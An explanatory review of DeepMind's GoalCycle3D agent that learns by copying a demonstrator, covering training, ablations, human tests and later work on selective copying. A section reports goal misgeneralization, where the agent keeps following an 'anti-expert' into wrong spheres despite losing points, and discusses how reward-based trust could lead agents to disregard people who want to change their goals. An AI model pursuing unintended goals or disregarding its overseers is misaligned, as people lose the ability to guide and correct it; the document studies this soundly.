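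Bhoopchand and colleagues trained their best agent in this way for more than 300 hours, or some 1.2 billion steps at about four million steps an hour. For roughly the first 100 hours, the agent learned to use the bot in small, simple worlds. Then the program began widening the ranges, and the agent's CT on tasks outside the training set dropped. The program stopped widening them until the agent had recovered, at around 150 hours. Some time after 200 hours, the upper limit on world size fell sharply and stayed unstable for a long time, probably because the program adjusts each feature independently.

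### From following to independence

The team also trained an agent without a curriculum on a single kind of task, with four spheres in a flat, empty world 16 meters across. This run shows most clearly how the agent's use of the bot develops over four phases.

At first the agent learned to move around and explored, but its score improved little. It then learned that following the bot earned reward, and CT during training rose to 0.75. In the third phase it began to remember the loop and kept going round it when the bot was hidden. CT approached 1, and the score kept rising.

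In the fourth phase, the agent tried spheres for itself, used the rewards to work out the loop, and then ran it more efficiently than the bot. Its score still rose, but CT fell back toward 0.

The agent could work out the right loop by trial and error because four spheres form only three possible loops, ignoring direction. Suppose it enters sphere A and then sphere B. If it loses a point at B, A and B are not neighbors, and only one loop fits. If it is rewarded, two loops remain, and the next sphere it tries will show which is right. With perfect memory and reasoning, it would make at most one mistake per episode, and none in a third of episodes. Losing one point matters little over 1,800 steps, and the agent does not have to wait for the bot to demonstrate the loop.

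With five spheres there are twelve possible loops, so an agent that experiments takes longer to find the right one and may make more mistakes. The bot can still show the whole order in one lap.

The team saw this kind of experimenting only in agents that had first learned from the bot. Following the bot presumably taught the agent that spheres are worth entering and that they have an order, after which it could look for the order itself. Eventually the agent no longer needed the bot, which is a good outcome for a developer who wants a capable agent. The team writes that it avoided the fourth phase for expediency, since it wanted to study copying, and that independence deserves further work.

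### Keeping the agent dependent

To hold the agent in the third phase, the team repeated the experiment and let the world grow. Whenever CT exceeded 0.8 during training, the upper limit on the world's size increased by one meter, until it reached 37 meters. The agent went through the first three phases as before, but CT then rose to nearly 1 and stayed above 0.7 for the rest of the run, so the agent did not enter the fourth phase.

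According to the team, the demonstrator must keep an information advantage over the agent so that copying remains a better strategy than experimenting. Otherwise, reinforcement learning will replace copying with experimentation. The team calls the range of suitable tasks a "Goldilocks zone", where tasks are easy enough that the agent can follow the bot but hard enough that it needs to. A fixed set of tasks gets easier for the agent as it improves, but expanding the set can keep the tasks within this range.

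The reason larger worlds would have this effect is less obvious. They add no loops, so the order is no harder to work out, but the walks between spheres are longer. The agent therefore makes fewer visits per episode and loses a larger share of its score with each mistake. Each new size may also have disrupted the agent's own methods before they became reliable. The experiment does not separate these explanations, or show whether the agent would have become independent with much more training in worlds of the maximum size, once the curriculum had stopped getting harder.

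The rule for adjusting the ranges also has a weakness. It makes tasks easier when CT is low, which is the right response if the agent has lost track of the bot. But CT is also low when the agent no longer needs the bot, and easier tasks would then only encourage it to keep working alone. The curriculum seems to work by moving to harder tasks before the agent becomes independent, and the rule wouldn't get an independent agent to follow the bot again.

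The DeepMind agent relied on the bot only while the tasks stayed hard to solve alone. This matters if people hope to guide such agents for a long time. To keep an agent relying on a demonstrator through further training, developers would have to keep finding tasks that are hard for it to solve alone, and there would be fewer of these as the agent became more capable.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

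*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* reports ablations, in which the team removed one ingredient at a time and trained the resulting agent from scratch to find out which ingredients mattered. The team trained every version ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. To test the curriculum, it compared an agent trained without it to one trained with the full recipe. To test the other ingredients, it used as a baseline an agent trained without a curriculum, in worlds of a fixed 20 × 20 meters with few obstacles, so that a weakened agent would still have a fair chance of learning something.

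| What the team removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert bot, and with it dropout and the attention loss | Score of about 0; agents learned to avoid the spheres |
| Memory | Score of about 0; agents retained little of what they had seen |
| The attention loss | Score of about 0; agents behaved as if they were alone |
| Expert dropout | Faster progress early on, but no recall and a lower CT |
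| The adaptive part of the curriculum, with tasks drawn at random from the same ranges | About half the CT of the full recipe |
| The whole curriculum, with the hardest settings from the start | Agents hardly learned |

The task is too hard for this algorithm without a demonstrator, as the first row shows. Solo agents in Goal Cycle learned to touch one tile, but the solo agents here did not even collect the free point for the first sphere.

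The agent without memory learned nothing useful, even though it could in principle have earned about half of the expert's score by following the bot whenever the bot was in view. Memory therefore seems to have mattered for following as well as for recall. Perhaps the agent needed it to connect the reward it had just received with the bot it had been following a moment earlier.

The agent trained without the attention loss ignored the bot, even though the bot was present in training and the agent had the memory to learn from it. To find the effect of the loss inside the trained networks, the team recorded the 512 numbers of the agent's belief over 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to predict from them whether the bot was present. For agents trained with the loss, the classifier did well and relied on a few "social neurons", whose activity changed sharply when the bot disappeared.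 The classifier could still predict the bot's presence from these neurons when the team replaced the activity of all the others with random values. For the agent trained without the loss, the classifier did poorly and no such neurons stood out.

Dropout is the only component whose removal helped at first. An agent that can always see the bot gains reward sooner, but it struggles when the bot leaves because it hasn't learned to act without it. The team treats this version as a stand-in for the best earlier method, by Ndousse and colleagues, whose agents also came to depend on visible experts. The match is only approximate, since this version still used DeepMind's attention loss instead of predicting the next view.

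The last two rows show that the order in which tasks became available made a large difference. Agents that met the full range of tasks in random order did well on some of them but copied less reliably overall, presumably because an agent that can't yet follow the bot across flat ground learns little from watching it jump over obstacles.

The team describes its recipe as a minimal set of sufficient ingredients. The ablations support this for one learning algorithm in one family of worlds, but they do not show that every agent would need the same ingredients. For example, Borsa and colleagues' learners followed an expert through their mazes without any extra loss, probably because a small map made the expert much easier to pick out.

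### What the method requires

The training method depends on features of GoalCycle3D that not every environment has. Developers must be able to generate many different tasks automatically, put an expert where the agent can see it, and hide that expert at will. They must also run the same task three times to calculate CT for the curriculum. All of this is straightforward in a simulator but much harder in a real office or kitchen.

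The team also lists conditions that its experiments took for granted:

- The agent can find a first reward fairly easily.
- The task needs no fine motor control.
- Episodes are short.
- No mistake is irreversible.
- All the goals are visible.
- The correct order stays the same throughout an episode.

Some of these strongly affect the kind of learning the method produces. Entering a wrong sphere loses the agent one point but leaves the world unchanged, so the agent can follow clumsily and learn from the result. The team suggests that similar methods should work for cooking, which is also a sequence of choices, but a cook can't take out excess salt. Because the order was fixed during training, whatever the agent remembered from the bot stayed true until the episode ended, so it didn't need to learn to recognize when a demonstration had gone out of date.

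Time is another constraint, because the agent benefits from remembering a demonstration only if it sees enough of it and retains it for long enough. In GoalCycle3D, the bot repeats a short loop, which gives the agent several chances to learn it. The trained agent's performance declined as worlds grew larger and each lap took longer, and the team expects that bigger worlds would need more training, a larger memory and longer stretches of experience for each update. A task that someone demonstrates only once, over an afternoon, would be much harder for the agent to learn.

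The demonstrator has to know something useful that the learner doesn't, and be good at showing it. In the survival game of Ye and colleagues, the gap in knowledge between the two was probably too small. In GoalCycle3D, the DeepMind team could guarantee the gap by scripting a demonstrator that was given the answer, but no one can write such a script for most tasks that people care about. The team proposes using each generation of trained agents as demonstrators for the next, though it did not test this. An agent that has only met nearly perfect demonstrators also gets no practice in recognizing a bad one.

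People could take the bot's place in principle, but hardly for a whole training run. Each experiment used 192 copies of the simulation at once. To have a person in every copy for 300 hours would take

$$192 \times 300 = 57{,}600$$

hours of human time, or close to 30 years of full-time work. So the team trained its agent entirely with bots, and kept its few human demonstrations for the tests.

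## What the 3D agent took from a human demonstration

One member of the DeepMind team provided the human demonstrations by playing each test task alone, knowing the correct order of the spheres. The team recorded the player's path and replayed it beside the trained agent. The agent could pass through the replayed figure, so collisions could not disturb the demonstration.

The human player moved differently from the bot. People play GoalCycle3D with a keyboard and a first-person camera view, and this player took a few seconds to get oriented and varied the path from lap to lap. But the player always headed for a sphere and played almost optimally.

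The team used recordings because it wanted to test copies of the agent saved at regular intervals during training, which would have taken too much of a live player's time. But a recorded player can't wait for an agent that has fallen behind, or go back to correct a mistake. The tests therefore measure how well the agent learns by watching a person, not how well a person can teach it.

The phrase "without human data" in the title of the team's first paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, refers only to training. DeepMind explains in its announcement that the agent learns from a single human demonstration "without ever training on human data". The team also chose which saved copy of the agent to analyze without using the human tests, picking one that had a high CT with bots and had trained on a wide range of tasks.

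### Scores with a human demonstrator

The test tasks came in three groups: empty worlds with four spheres, empty worlds with five spheres, and worlds with obstacles and four or five spheres. The team picked the tasks by hand to cover a variety of layouts, without looking at how well its agents did on them.

The agent is very unlikely to have seen any of these layouts in training. In their supplement, Bhoopchand and colleagues divide a flat world 32 meters across into 25 blocks, each big enough for one sphere. Five spheres can then occupy 53,130 different sets of blocks, and there are 56 ways to choose their five colors from the eight available, which makes

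$$53{,}130 \times 56 \approx 3 \text{ million}$$

layouts. Training used at most 50 of these and testing 12, so the chance that any test layout had also appeared in training is about 1 in 5,000.

With the human demonstrator, the agent's CT in empty four-sphere worlds reached 0.85 by the end of training. The team's best agents had trained only with five spheres, which is a harder task than four.

An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing has a CT of 0.75, so 0.85 implies some memory. It is possible to work out how much, at a minimum, if the agent scores about zero alone and never outscores the person. Its gain with the demonstrator present throughout, G_1, is then at most 1. Since CT is the average of G_1 and G_2,

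$$G_2 = 2 \times 0.85 - G_1 \geq 0.70.$$

G_2 comes from the episodes in which the demonstrator leaves halfway. The first half can contribute at most 0.50 to it, so at least 0.20 came from the second half, when the agent was alone. An agent that remembered the demonstration perfectly would have added 0.50 in the second half, so this agent kept up at least 40% of the demonstrator's rate of scoring. If it followed and remembered equally well, the figure would be 85%.

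CT was lower with five spheres, even though the agent had trained with five. Bhoopchand and colleagues say the agent could still remember the order of five spheres but performed worse in larger worlds. The size of the test worlds is not entirely clear. In the article, they describe the empty ones as 20 meters across, but in the supplement they treat all the test worlds as 32 meters across, larger than any the agent had trained in.

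Human demonstrations may also be harder to copy than a bot's. In the earlier experiment that varied only the size of the world, CT stayed lower in the human tests than in training, even after the training worlds became larger than the test worlds. The team suspects this was partly because the demonstrator changed from a bot to a human.

### How long the agent remembered

To find out how long the memory lasts, the team ran episodes of 9,000 steps, five times as long as any in training. They scored each block of 900 steps, called a trial, separately. The demonstrator was present only in the first trial. The agent then had nine trials alone in the same world, with the same order of spheres and no reset of its memory. The team did this in the four-sphere test worlds with both the bot and the human recordings.

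The agent kept visiting the spheres correctly after the demonstrator left, and its score stayed high for several trials before declining. An agent trained without expert dropout could not get through even the first trial on its own. It had also trained without the curriculum, so dropout may not explain the whole difference. In the ablations, however, removing only dropout also prevented recall.

The agent probably did not have to remember the original demonstration for thousands of steps. Once it was alone, it earned a point for each correct sphere, and its network receives the latest reward as an input, so every successful lap showed it the right order again. This would explain how a network trained on stretches of 800 steps could keep to that order for much longer. It also suggests that the agent would forget sooner in a task where it could not practice, or got no feedback when it did.

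### Harder worlds, more spheres and clumsier bots

For a broader set of tests the team went back to bots, which it could vary at will. The bot was visible for the first 900 steps of each episode and hidden for the other 900. The team divided the agent's score over the whole episode by the bot's score in its 900 steps:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent's score in 1,800 steps}}{\text{bot's score in 900 steps}}.$$

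An agent that follows the demonstrator perfectly but remembers nothing scores 1, and one that also remembers perfectly scores 2. The team tested values up to about 20% outside the ranges used in training.

| What varied | In training | In the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the world | 20–26 m | 18–31 m | Gradual decline as worlds grew |
| Height setting for bumps in the ground | 0–3.4 | 0–4.1 | Gradual decline |
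| Upright obstacles per square meter | 0–0.0255 | 0–0.031 | Steady until well outside the training range |
| Number of spheres | 5 | 4, 5 and 6 | Good recall with 4 and 5, mixed with 6 |
| Speed setting of the bot | 9.0–13.7 | 7.2–16.4 | Consistent recall |

The agent handled most single changes but had more trouble when several were combined. Its score fell below 1 when the terrain and obstacles were both near the hardest settings tested. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes the agent in those settings as following almost perfectly but unable to remember.

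The agent remembered five-sphere loops of every shape. With six spheres, it remembered loops that didn't cross themselves. When a six-sphere loop had many crossings, the agent could follow the bot but not repeat the route afterwards. Loops with several crossings also tend to be longer.

The team then added random noise to the bot's movements. The agent had never encountered such noise in training. With up to 30% noise, it could still work out the route and remember it. At 50%, it still scored by following the bot while the bot was there, but it could no longer continue alone. Above 50%, the bot was no longer a usable guide.

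Recall probably failed first because it is harder than following. The agent can follow a wobbling bot by staying close and entering the same spheres, but to remember the route it has to work out the order from a path full of detours. The result is encouraging for learning from human demonstrators, who rarely move as steadily as a scripted bot. But a bot with noisy movements still heads for the right spheres, so the result doesn't show much about learning from a demonstrator who is confidently mistaken, and the agent does copy wrong routes.

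### The two-option test

An agent might do better when a demonstrator is present without learning anything from it. Another figure's presence alone might prompt the agent to start exploring, and it could then find the order for itself. CT would not distinguish this from learning the order from the demonstrator.

Researchers who study animals have the same problem. *Imitation*, a 2021 primer by the psychologist Heyes, gives the example of a baboon that watches another pick up a stick with its whole hand and then does the same. The observer may have copied the grip, or it may have used that grip anyway. The usual solution, which Heyes calls the gold standard, is the two-action test, in which some animals watch one way of doing a task and others watch an equally good alternative. If each group tends to use the method it saw, the demonstration must have made the difference. Another method shows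 a control group the stick rising by itself. This is weaker because, even if only the animals that saw a live demonstrator use its grip, the demonstrator may simply have made them more interested in the stick.

In GoalCycle3D, the agent can go round the loop in either direction for the same reward. The team picked the bot's direction at random in each task. Over 1,000 trials, every complete, correct lap that the agent made was in the same direction as the bot's.

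An agent that found the loop independently would have no reason to prefer the bot's direction, and would match it about half the time. So would an agent with a fixed habit of going clockwise. If each trial were a coin toss, the chance of 1,000 matches in a row would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1000} \approx 10^{-301}.$$

Nothing else in the world indicated which way the bot would go, so the agent must have got the direction from the bot. While the bot was visible, the agent could match its direction just by following it. The agent kept to the same direction after the bot had gone, which is stronger evidence because it could then only have been relying on memory.

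The perfect result covers only the laps that the agent completed correctly, so it doesn't show how often the agent succeeded. It also doesn't show imitation in the strict sense Heyes prefers, which is copying how the parts of a body move relative to one another, because the test compared only the direction of travel. The lack of evidence for strict imitation hardly matters for human guidance, since someone showing a robot which bin to put a battery in cares much more about where the battery ends up than about how the robot bends its arm.

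### Neurons for the demonstrator and for the spheres

The classifier that detected the bot's presence from the agent's memory gave more than 90% of its weight to the few "social neurons". A chart in DeepMind's announcement shows one of these neurons staying near zero while the bot is there and jumping to about 0.15 when it disappears.

The team tested these neurons by replacing either their values or those of all the other neurons with random ones. It calls these changes causal interventions, but they altered the classifier's input, not the agent. The results show that information about the bot's presence is concentrated in a few neurons, but not whether the agent uses it to decide what to do. A more direct test would overwrite the social neurons in a running agent and check whether it stops following a bot in plain view. Without such a test, a developer could perhaps read these neurons to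 check that the agent had detected a person, but not to predict whether it would do what the person demonstrated.

Another neuron becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while the agent is inside. Its activity dips slightly just before the agent leaves, then drops to about zero. This happens with or without the bot. The neuron also responds when the agent re-enters the sphere it has just left, which earns no reward, so its activity doesn't simply track reward.

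When the agent was alone, the neuron's response was weaker if the sphere was wrong or the agent had just visited it. With the bot present, losing a point did not weaken the response. The team suggests that the neuron's activity represents anticipated reward. If so, the agent may have kept expecting reward when it was with the bot, even while losing points, which would fit its habit of following bad demonstrations. But this interpretation is based on plots of a few episodes, and the team reports no interventions on this neuron.

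### One player, one kind of task

All the human results come from one player, a team member who knew the correct order. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't make statistical claims about people in general. Someone unfamiliar with the game might hesitate longer, stop to look around or forget the order halfway through. The noise tests cover some of this clumsiness, but their random jitter doesn't model pauses for thought well.

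The task also leaves people little room to differ. Anyone who knows the order will visit the same spheres in one of two directions, so people differ mostly in how they get from one sphere to the next. By contrast, two people cooking the same dish might chop, season and clean up in different orders, and the agent would have to work out which differences mattered. The team says it would need tasks with more strategic variety to find out how well this kind of copying generalizes.

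The tests also don't distinguish between an agent that remembered a path through space and one that remembered the order of the spheres. The spheres stay where they are throughout an episode, so both kinds of memory lead to the same behavior. The two-option test doesn't help, because reversing the order also reverses the path. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose, but did not run, a test in which the spheres move when the demonstrator disappears but their order stays the same. An agent that had learned the order could use the colors to find the spheres in their new positions, whereas one that had learned only the path would walk to where they used to be.

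## When the demonstrator is wrong

The DeepMind agent copied bad demonstrators as faithfully as good ones. It followed them into the wrong spheres and repeated their mistakes after they left, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

### Following a bot into the wrong spheres

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the trained agent separately with the usual expert, a partner that moved at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a sphere out of order. The worlds were 32 meters across, with obstacles and five spheres. The team ran each pairing with 100 random seeds and kept the partner visible throughout, so the agent never had to rely on memory.

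With an expert to follow, the agent did about as well as the expert, as randomly picked recordings on the companion website for *Goal Misgeneralization* show. It could therefore cope with the obstacles and the size of the worlds. With the anti-expert, it kept following and scored well below zero, far worse than the 0 or 1 that doing nothing or acting at random usually earns.

The size of the loss follows from the scoring rules, under which only the first sphere is sure to earn a point. An agent that follows the expert through n spheres scores n, while an agent that follows the anti-expert through n spheres scores

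$$1 - (n-1) = 2 - n.$$

After 20 spheres, that would be 20 points against −18.

Shah and colleagues would instead have wanted the agent to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, lose a point at the second, and then start looking for the right order itself. It had the information to do this, since it observes its own rewards.

The bad demonstration could even have revealed the right order. Suppose the correct loop is A, B, C, D, E. The agent may go round in either direction, so from each sphere two of the other four are right and two are wrong. The wrong moves form another loop: A, C, E, B, D. An agent that followed the anti-expert round this loop and noticed that it lost a point on every move could conclude that the moves it had not tried were right. Borsa and colleagues' learner made a similar inference when it watched an expert with opposite interests and took the other fruit,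 but it had trained with such an expert.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* plots single episodes in which the bot was wrong only part of the time. In one, the bot showed a wrong route for 900 steps and then disappeared, and the agent continued along the wrong route alone. In another, the bot led the agent correctly for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong route, and the agent kept following it. The agent can keep to a correct route from memory, so it could probably have kept scoring after the switch by ignoring the bot.

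### A wrong goal or a missing skill

Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training situations. They distinguish it from cases where an agent stops functioning. When they flipped the agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Beside the anti-expert, it still avoided obstacles and kept up with its partner, but it followed the partner instead of visiting the spheres in the right order.

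"Goal" here describes only behavior. An agent's behavior is consistent with a goal if the agent does well at it, even if the network contains no representation of that goal. The definition also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. The researchers provisionally take this to mean that developers could get the agent to do the task well with a little tuning, much faster than by training it from scratch.

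It is less clear that the agent meets this last condition. It can't solve the task without a demonstrator, so it may not know how to find the right order after rejecting a bad one. Shah and colleagues say it can move through the world and imitate another agent, but they don't list experimenting with the spheres among its abilities.

But a missing skill can't explain the whole result, because an agent that doesn't know the right order can still stop entering spheres when it loses points for doing so. In the episode where the bot switched to a wrong route, the agent had already followed the right one, so that single episode is arguably better evidence of a wrong goal than the larger experiment with the anti-expert.

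Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) designed most of their other examples to produce goal misgeneralization, but this one came from existing work. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* describes it as behavior "that we didn't design". Edward Hughes, one of the agent's developers, had pointed it out to them. The anti-expert was a deliberate test, but no one had trained the agent to fail it. The problem can therefore arise in ordinary research, though one case doesn't show how often.

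### Why the agent had not learned to check

Following the bot earned no reward in itself, so the developers had not rewarded the wrong thing. But the bot was always right, so "do what the partner shows" and "visit the spheres in the right order" led to the same actions and earned the same reward. The reward therefore didn't favor the second rule. Hiding the bot for part of each episode didn't separate the two rules either, because the route the agent remembered was also correct.

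Training may even have discouraged the agent from checking. The bot was always right in training, so if the agent lost a point while following it, the agent had made the mistake, perhaps by brushing against a sphere on the way. The best response was then to go back to the bot.

A simple model shows how bad partners could change this. Suppose that a share q of training episodes contains a bad partner. An agent that follows regardless loses L points in such an episode, while an agent that leaves after the first penalties earns S. Checking also has a cost, because the agent will sometimes make a mistake of its own and leave a good partner. If this costs it m points on average in each episode with a good partner, checking pays only when

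$$q(S+L) > (1-q)\,m, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \frac{m}{S+L+m}.$$

DeepMind's training included no bad partners (q = 0), so checking could only lose points. Suppose, with invented figures, that following a bad partner loses 18 points, leaving it earns nothing (S = 0), and leaving good partners by mistake loses 2. Checking would then raise the average score only if bad partners appeared in more than one episode in ten. If the agent were good at finding the order alone, S would be higher and checking would be worthwhile with fewer bad partners.

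### Could this be deference to people?

The agent followed the demonstrator and lost points it could have kept, which looks like a defect but might also seem like deference. People who want to keep guiding an agent may not want it to drop their guidance whenever following it would lower the agent's own reward. If a colleague shows the office robot a longer way around a wet floor, the robot should take it, even if it then empties fewer bins.

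To defer to people, however, the agent would have to treat them differently from other things that move. Its LIDAR labels every player "avatar", whether a person or a program controls it. The human player moved differently from the bot, but training never rewarded the agent for telling the two apart. The agent presumably followed the human player for the same reason it followed the bot.

The agent doesn't distinguish a good guide from a bad one either. Human players see each figure's current score in a box above it, but the agent doesn't. It does observe its own losses, but it still didn't leave the anti-expert.

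In GoalCycle3D, the reward represents what the developers want, so an agent that follows the anti-expert is disregarding people in favor of a bot. If the reward were mistaken and the demonstrator were right, following the demonstrator would be useful, but only by luck. An office robot with this habit would follow a prankster or a malfunctioning cleaning robot as readily as it followed its colleagues.

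The agent's habit of following the demonstrator also might not survive further training. In these tests the agent's weights were fixed, so it received penalties as input but they could not change its weights. If training continued with the anti-expert, the penalties would change the weights, and the agent would probably learn to stop following it.

### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with varied experts, including some that are noisy and some whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect this to teach the agent whom to copy and when (selective social learning), but they did not test the idea.

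Shah and colleagues tested the general idea in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, and the coin is normally at the far right. An agent trained this way learned to run to the end of the level, and it usually ignored a coin placed in the middle. Varying the coin's position within only the last fifth of the level during training was enough to teach the agent to go for the coin wherever it was.

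The researchers knew to vary the coin's position, though. In general, developers have to foresee which features of training might change later, and Shah and colleagues consider this the core difficulty. They point out that even the training data for image classifiers often lacks the relevant variety. One classifier for skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler.

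Demonstrators can be wrong in different ways. Training with noisy bots might teach an agent to ignore small deviations in a mostly correct route, but that doesn't help against an anti-expert that walks steadily to the wrong sphere. Training with anti-experts might teach it to stop following a demonstrator that is wrong from the start, but not one that is right for ten laps and then changes. An agent might also learn to recognize the bad bots it has met without learning to judge demonstrators in general.

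Shah and colleagues discuss another approach, in which the system keeps several policies that all fit the training data and defers to people when those policies disagree. In GoalCycle3D, a policy of following the demonstrator and a policy of seeking the right order would choose different actions soon after the anti-expert made its first wrong move. The system could then ask someone before losing more points. But a system that acts only when all its policies agree may be too cautious to be useful.

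### How other learners choose whom to copy

Learners in simpler settings do choose between good and bad demonstrators, and one way is to compare their payoffs, if these are visible. Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network whose 100 copies searched for strings of 15 zeros and ones with high payoffs, which depended on how the digits combined. At each of 200 steps, every copy saw the solutions of three randomly chosen neighbors, their payoffs and ranking, and how common each solution was. Each copy's reward was the payoff of its own solution.

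The network began by choosing at random, with no instruction to copy and no indication of which inputs were payoffs. After about 1,500 rounds of training it copied the most common solution, and after about 2,500 it copied the best one. Later it copied the best neighbor only if that neighbor's payoff was higher than its own, and otherwise searched at random. Its average payoff was 83.03, compared with 77.54 for the best of twelve fixed rules.

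A demonstrator's high score is a less useful guide when the demonstrator wants something different from the learner. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) studied how people handle this. In their study, 150 adults each moved through small grid worlds and scored points by collecting a colored gem. Before each turn, participants watched two simulated agents choose gems. One agent valued the gems as the participant did, and the other valued them differently.

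In two levels, the researchers hid the gems' locations, so participants could see only which way each agent had gone. In each, 63 of 72 participants took a path closer to that of the agent that shared their values. In two levels where all the gems were new and participants did not know their worth, 50 and then 55 of the 72 still did. The other 78 participants had to choose between two unfamiliar agents, having seen only how these agents' choices compared with those of the earlier ones. In the first such level, 52 followed the agent more likely to share their values, but in the second only 41 did, which is no better than chance. The researchers suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they hadn't tried.

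Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026) gave their learner less information in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. This learner saw what other agents chose but not what they earned, and it knew nothing about their aims or skill, so it had to judge them by its own experience.

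Its rule can be written as a score for each demonstrator i,

$$Z_i = \sum_a p(a)\, d_i(a)^{1/c},$$

where p(a) is the probability, given the learner's own experience, that option a is the best. The term d_i(a) is the learner's estimate of how often demonstrator i now chooses that option, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The learner gives itself a score in the same way, using p in place of d_i, and goes with the highest. If a demonstrator wins, the learner chooses each option with a probability proportional to its term in that demonstrator's sum, which combines both sources of evidence. Mirzaei and colleagues express the rule as minimizing a "free energy", a quantity borrowed from physics, which at its minimum equals −c log Z_i.

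Suppose there are three options, c is 0.5, and the learner's experience gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being the best. One demonstrator chooses the first option 90% of the time, another chooses the third 90% of the time, and each splits its remaining choices equally. The scores are then:

| Whom the learner could follow | Z |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator that favors the first option | 0.49 |
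| Itself | 0.24 |
| Demonstrator that favors the third option | 0.08 |

The learner follows the first demonstrator. If only the other one were present, it would rely on itself.

The rule has a weakness at the start. Before the learner has any experience, p is 1/3 for every option, so a consistent bad demonstrator and a consistent good one both score 0.27, while the learner itself scores 0.11. The learner has no reason to prefer the good demonstrator until its own rewards show the difference.

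In the experiments, the learner chose among ten options, the best of which gave a reward 90% of the time. When the only other agent always chose the worst option, the learner soon went back to learning alone and did about as well as a learner with no other agents present. It also identified the one useful agent in a group with three that always chose the worst option and two that chose at random. In another test, one demonstrator went from perfect to random while a second went from random to perfect, and the learner changed its ratings to match. The learner could also benefit from agents that were still learning themselves. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, their method eventually settles on the best policy.

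### What a 3D agent would need

| Learner | What it observes of others | What a 3D agent would need to do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Jeong's network | Solutions and payoffs | A view of the demonstrator's score |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues' participants | Paths, and in some levels the gems chosen | Some known rewards to compare, and a way to recognize demonstrators |
| Mirzaei and colleagues' learner | Choices, but not rewards | A way to link its own penalties to the partner's choices |

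The bandit learner's situation is the closest to that of the DeepMind agent, which also sees what its partner does but observes only its own rewards. Evidence of a bad demonstrator is clearer in GoalCycle3D. In the bandit experiments, even the best option failed one time in ten, so a single failure meant little. In GoalCycle3D, an agent that copies a good guide exactly never loses a point, so a penalty as early as the second sphere is strong evidence that the guide is bad.

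However, the bandit learner gets a list of choices, while the 3D agent has to infer them from its partner's movements and must not blame its partner for its own mistakes. The bandit learner could also try the same options 2,000 times, but an episode of GoalCycle3D allows perhaps two dozen visits to spheres. Mirzaei and colleagues wrote the selection rule into their learner, whereas the DeepMind agent would have to learn one through training.

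Ha and Jeong show that training can produce such a rule when the learner sees others' payoffs. Developers could test this in 3D by giving the agent the score box that human players see. Ndousse and colleagues' experts changed color for a similar purpose. Cook and colleagues let some of their learners observe a whole earlier generation and learn whom to imitate. But people in a real office don't display scores, and copying a string of digits is much easier than following someone through a landscape.

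The learners in the gem study differ most from the DeepMind agent, because they were people with a lifetime of experience in judging others. Comparing values also requires remembering who chose what. The LIDAR labels all figures the same, so an agent that met several demonstrators would have trouble recognizing one that had misled it before.

In all three studies, a good demonstrator is one whose behavior fits the learner's own reward. This standard would protect an agent from an anti-expert, but it could also lead the office robot to ignore the colleague who shows it the longer way around the wet floor. Someone who wants to change what an agent pursues will often demonstrate things that reduce its reward, which makes them a bad guide by this standard. To preserve such a person's influence, developers would need to give the agent some other reason to trust people, or train it in situations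 where following them increases its reward in the long run despite an immediate loss.

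## Agents that learn from earlier generations of agents

The DeepMind team suggested that each generation of trained agents could demonstrate for the next. Cook and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the DeepMind agent, tested this in three small simulated tasks. Each generation watched the previous generation's best agent, tried things for itself and then supplied the next demonstrator. The agents improved over several generations, an effect the researchers call cultural accumulation.

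If a person gave the first demonstration in a chain like this, that person might influence later agents that never saw the person. The experiments used only artificial demonstrators, so they did not test this.

### Training beside an expert that makes mistakes

The agents had to learn from another agent within an episode, work alone by the end of it so that their own behavior was worth watching, and explore enough to improve on what they had seen.

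Cook and colleagues split each training episode into K trials in the same world. The agent keeps its memory from one trial to the next. An expert bot with privileged information about the solution acts in the same world, and in trial k, counting from zero, the agent sees the bot at each step with probability

$$p_k = 1 - \frac{k}{K-1}.$$

With four trials, the probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the agent is always alone in the last trial of an episode and can score only by using what it remembers or works out. DeepMind's expert dropout instead hid the bot at random moments.

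The researchers also make the bot unreliable by corrupting its information about the solution, so it sometimes pursues a wrong answer as purposefully as a right one. DeepMind's agent had trained only with a bot that was always right. Here, an agent that copies the bot faithfully also copies its errors, so it can score higher by checking whether the bot is right.

There is no prediction loss or attention loss. The agent has only its own reward to learn from.

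### How one generation teaches the next

After training the agents, the researchers freeze their weights, remove the expert bot and put the agents in a new world. The first generation has no one useful to watch, because its demonstrator is a copy of the agent with a blank memory. Each member works through its K trials in a separate copy of the world.

The researchers then pick the agent that earned the most reward in its last trial and load the memory it had at the start of that trial into the next demonstrator. They reload this memory at the start of every trial, so the new agents always see the demonstrator repeat that agent's last trial. The new agents start with blank memories and see the demonstrator less and less often, as in training. The best of them becomes the demonstrator for the next generation.

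All generations share the same network weights, but each new generation starts with a fresh memory. Its agents can pick up what earlier generations accumulated only from behavior they can see.

The other version of the method needs no expert bot. The agent learns by updating its weights, and a lifetime is a whole training run. Each generation starts from random weights and trains in a world that also contains the best network of the previous generation, now frozen. At training step t of T, the new network sees its predecessor with probability 1 − t/(T − 1), so by the end it is training alone.

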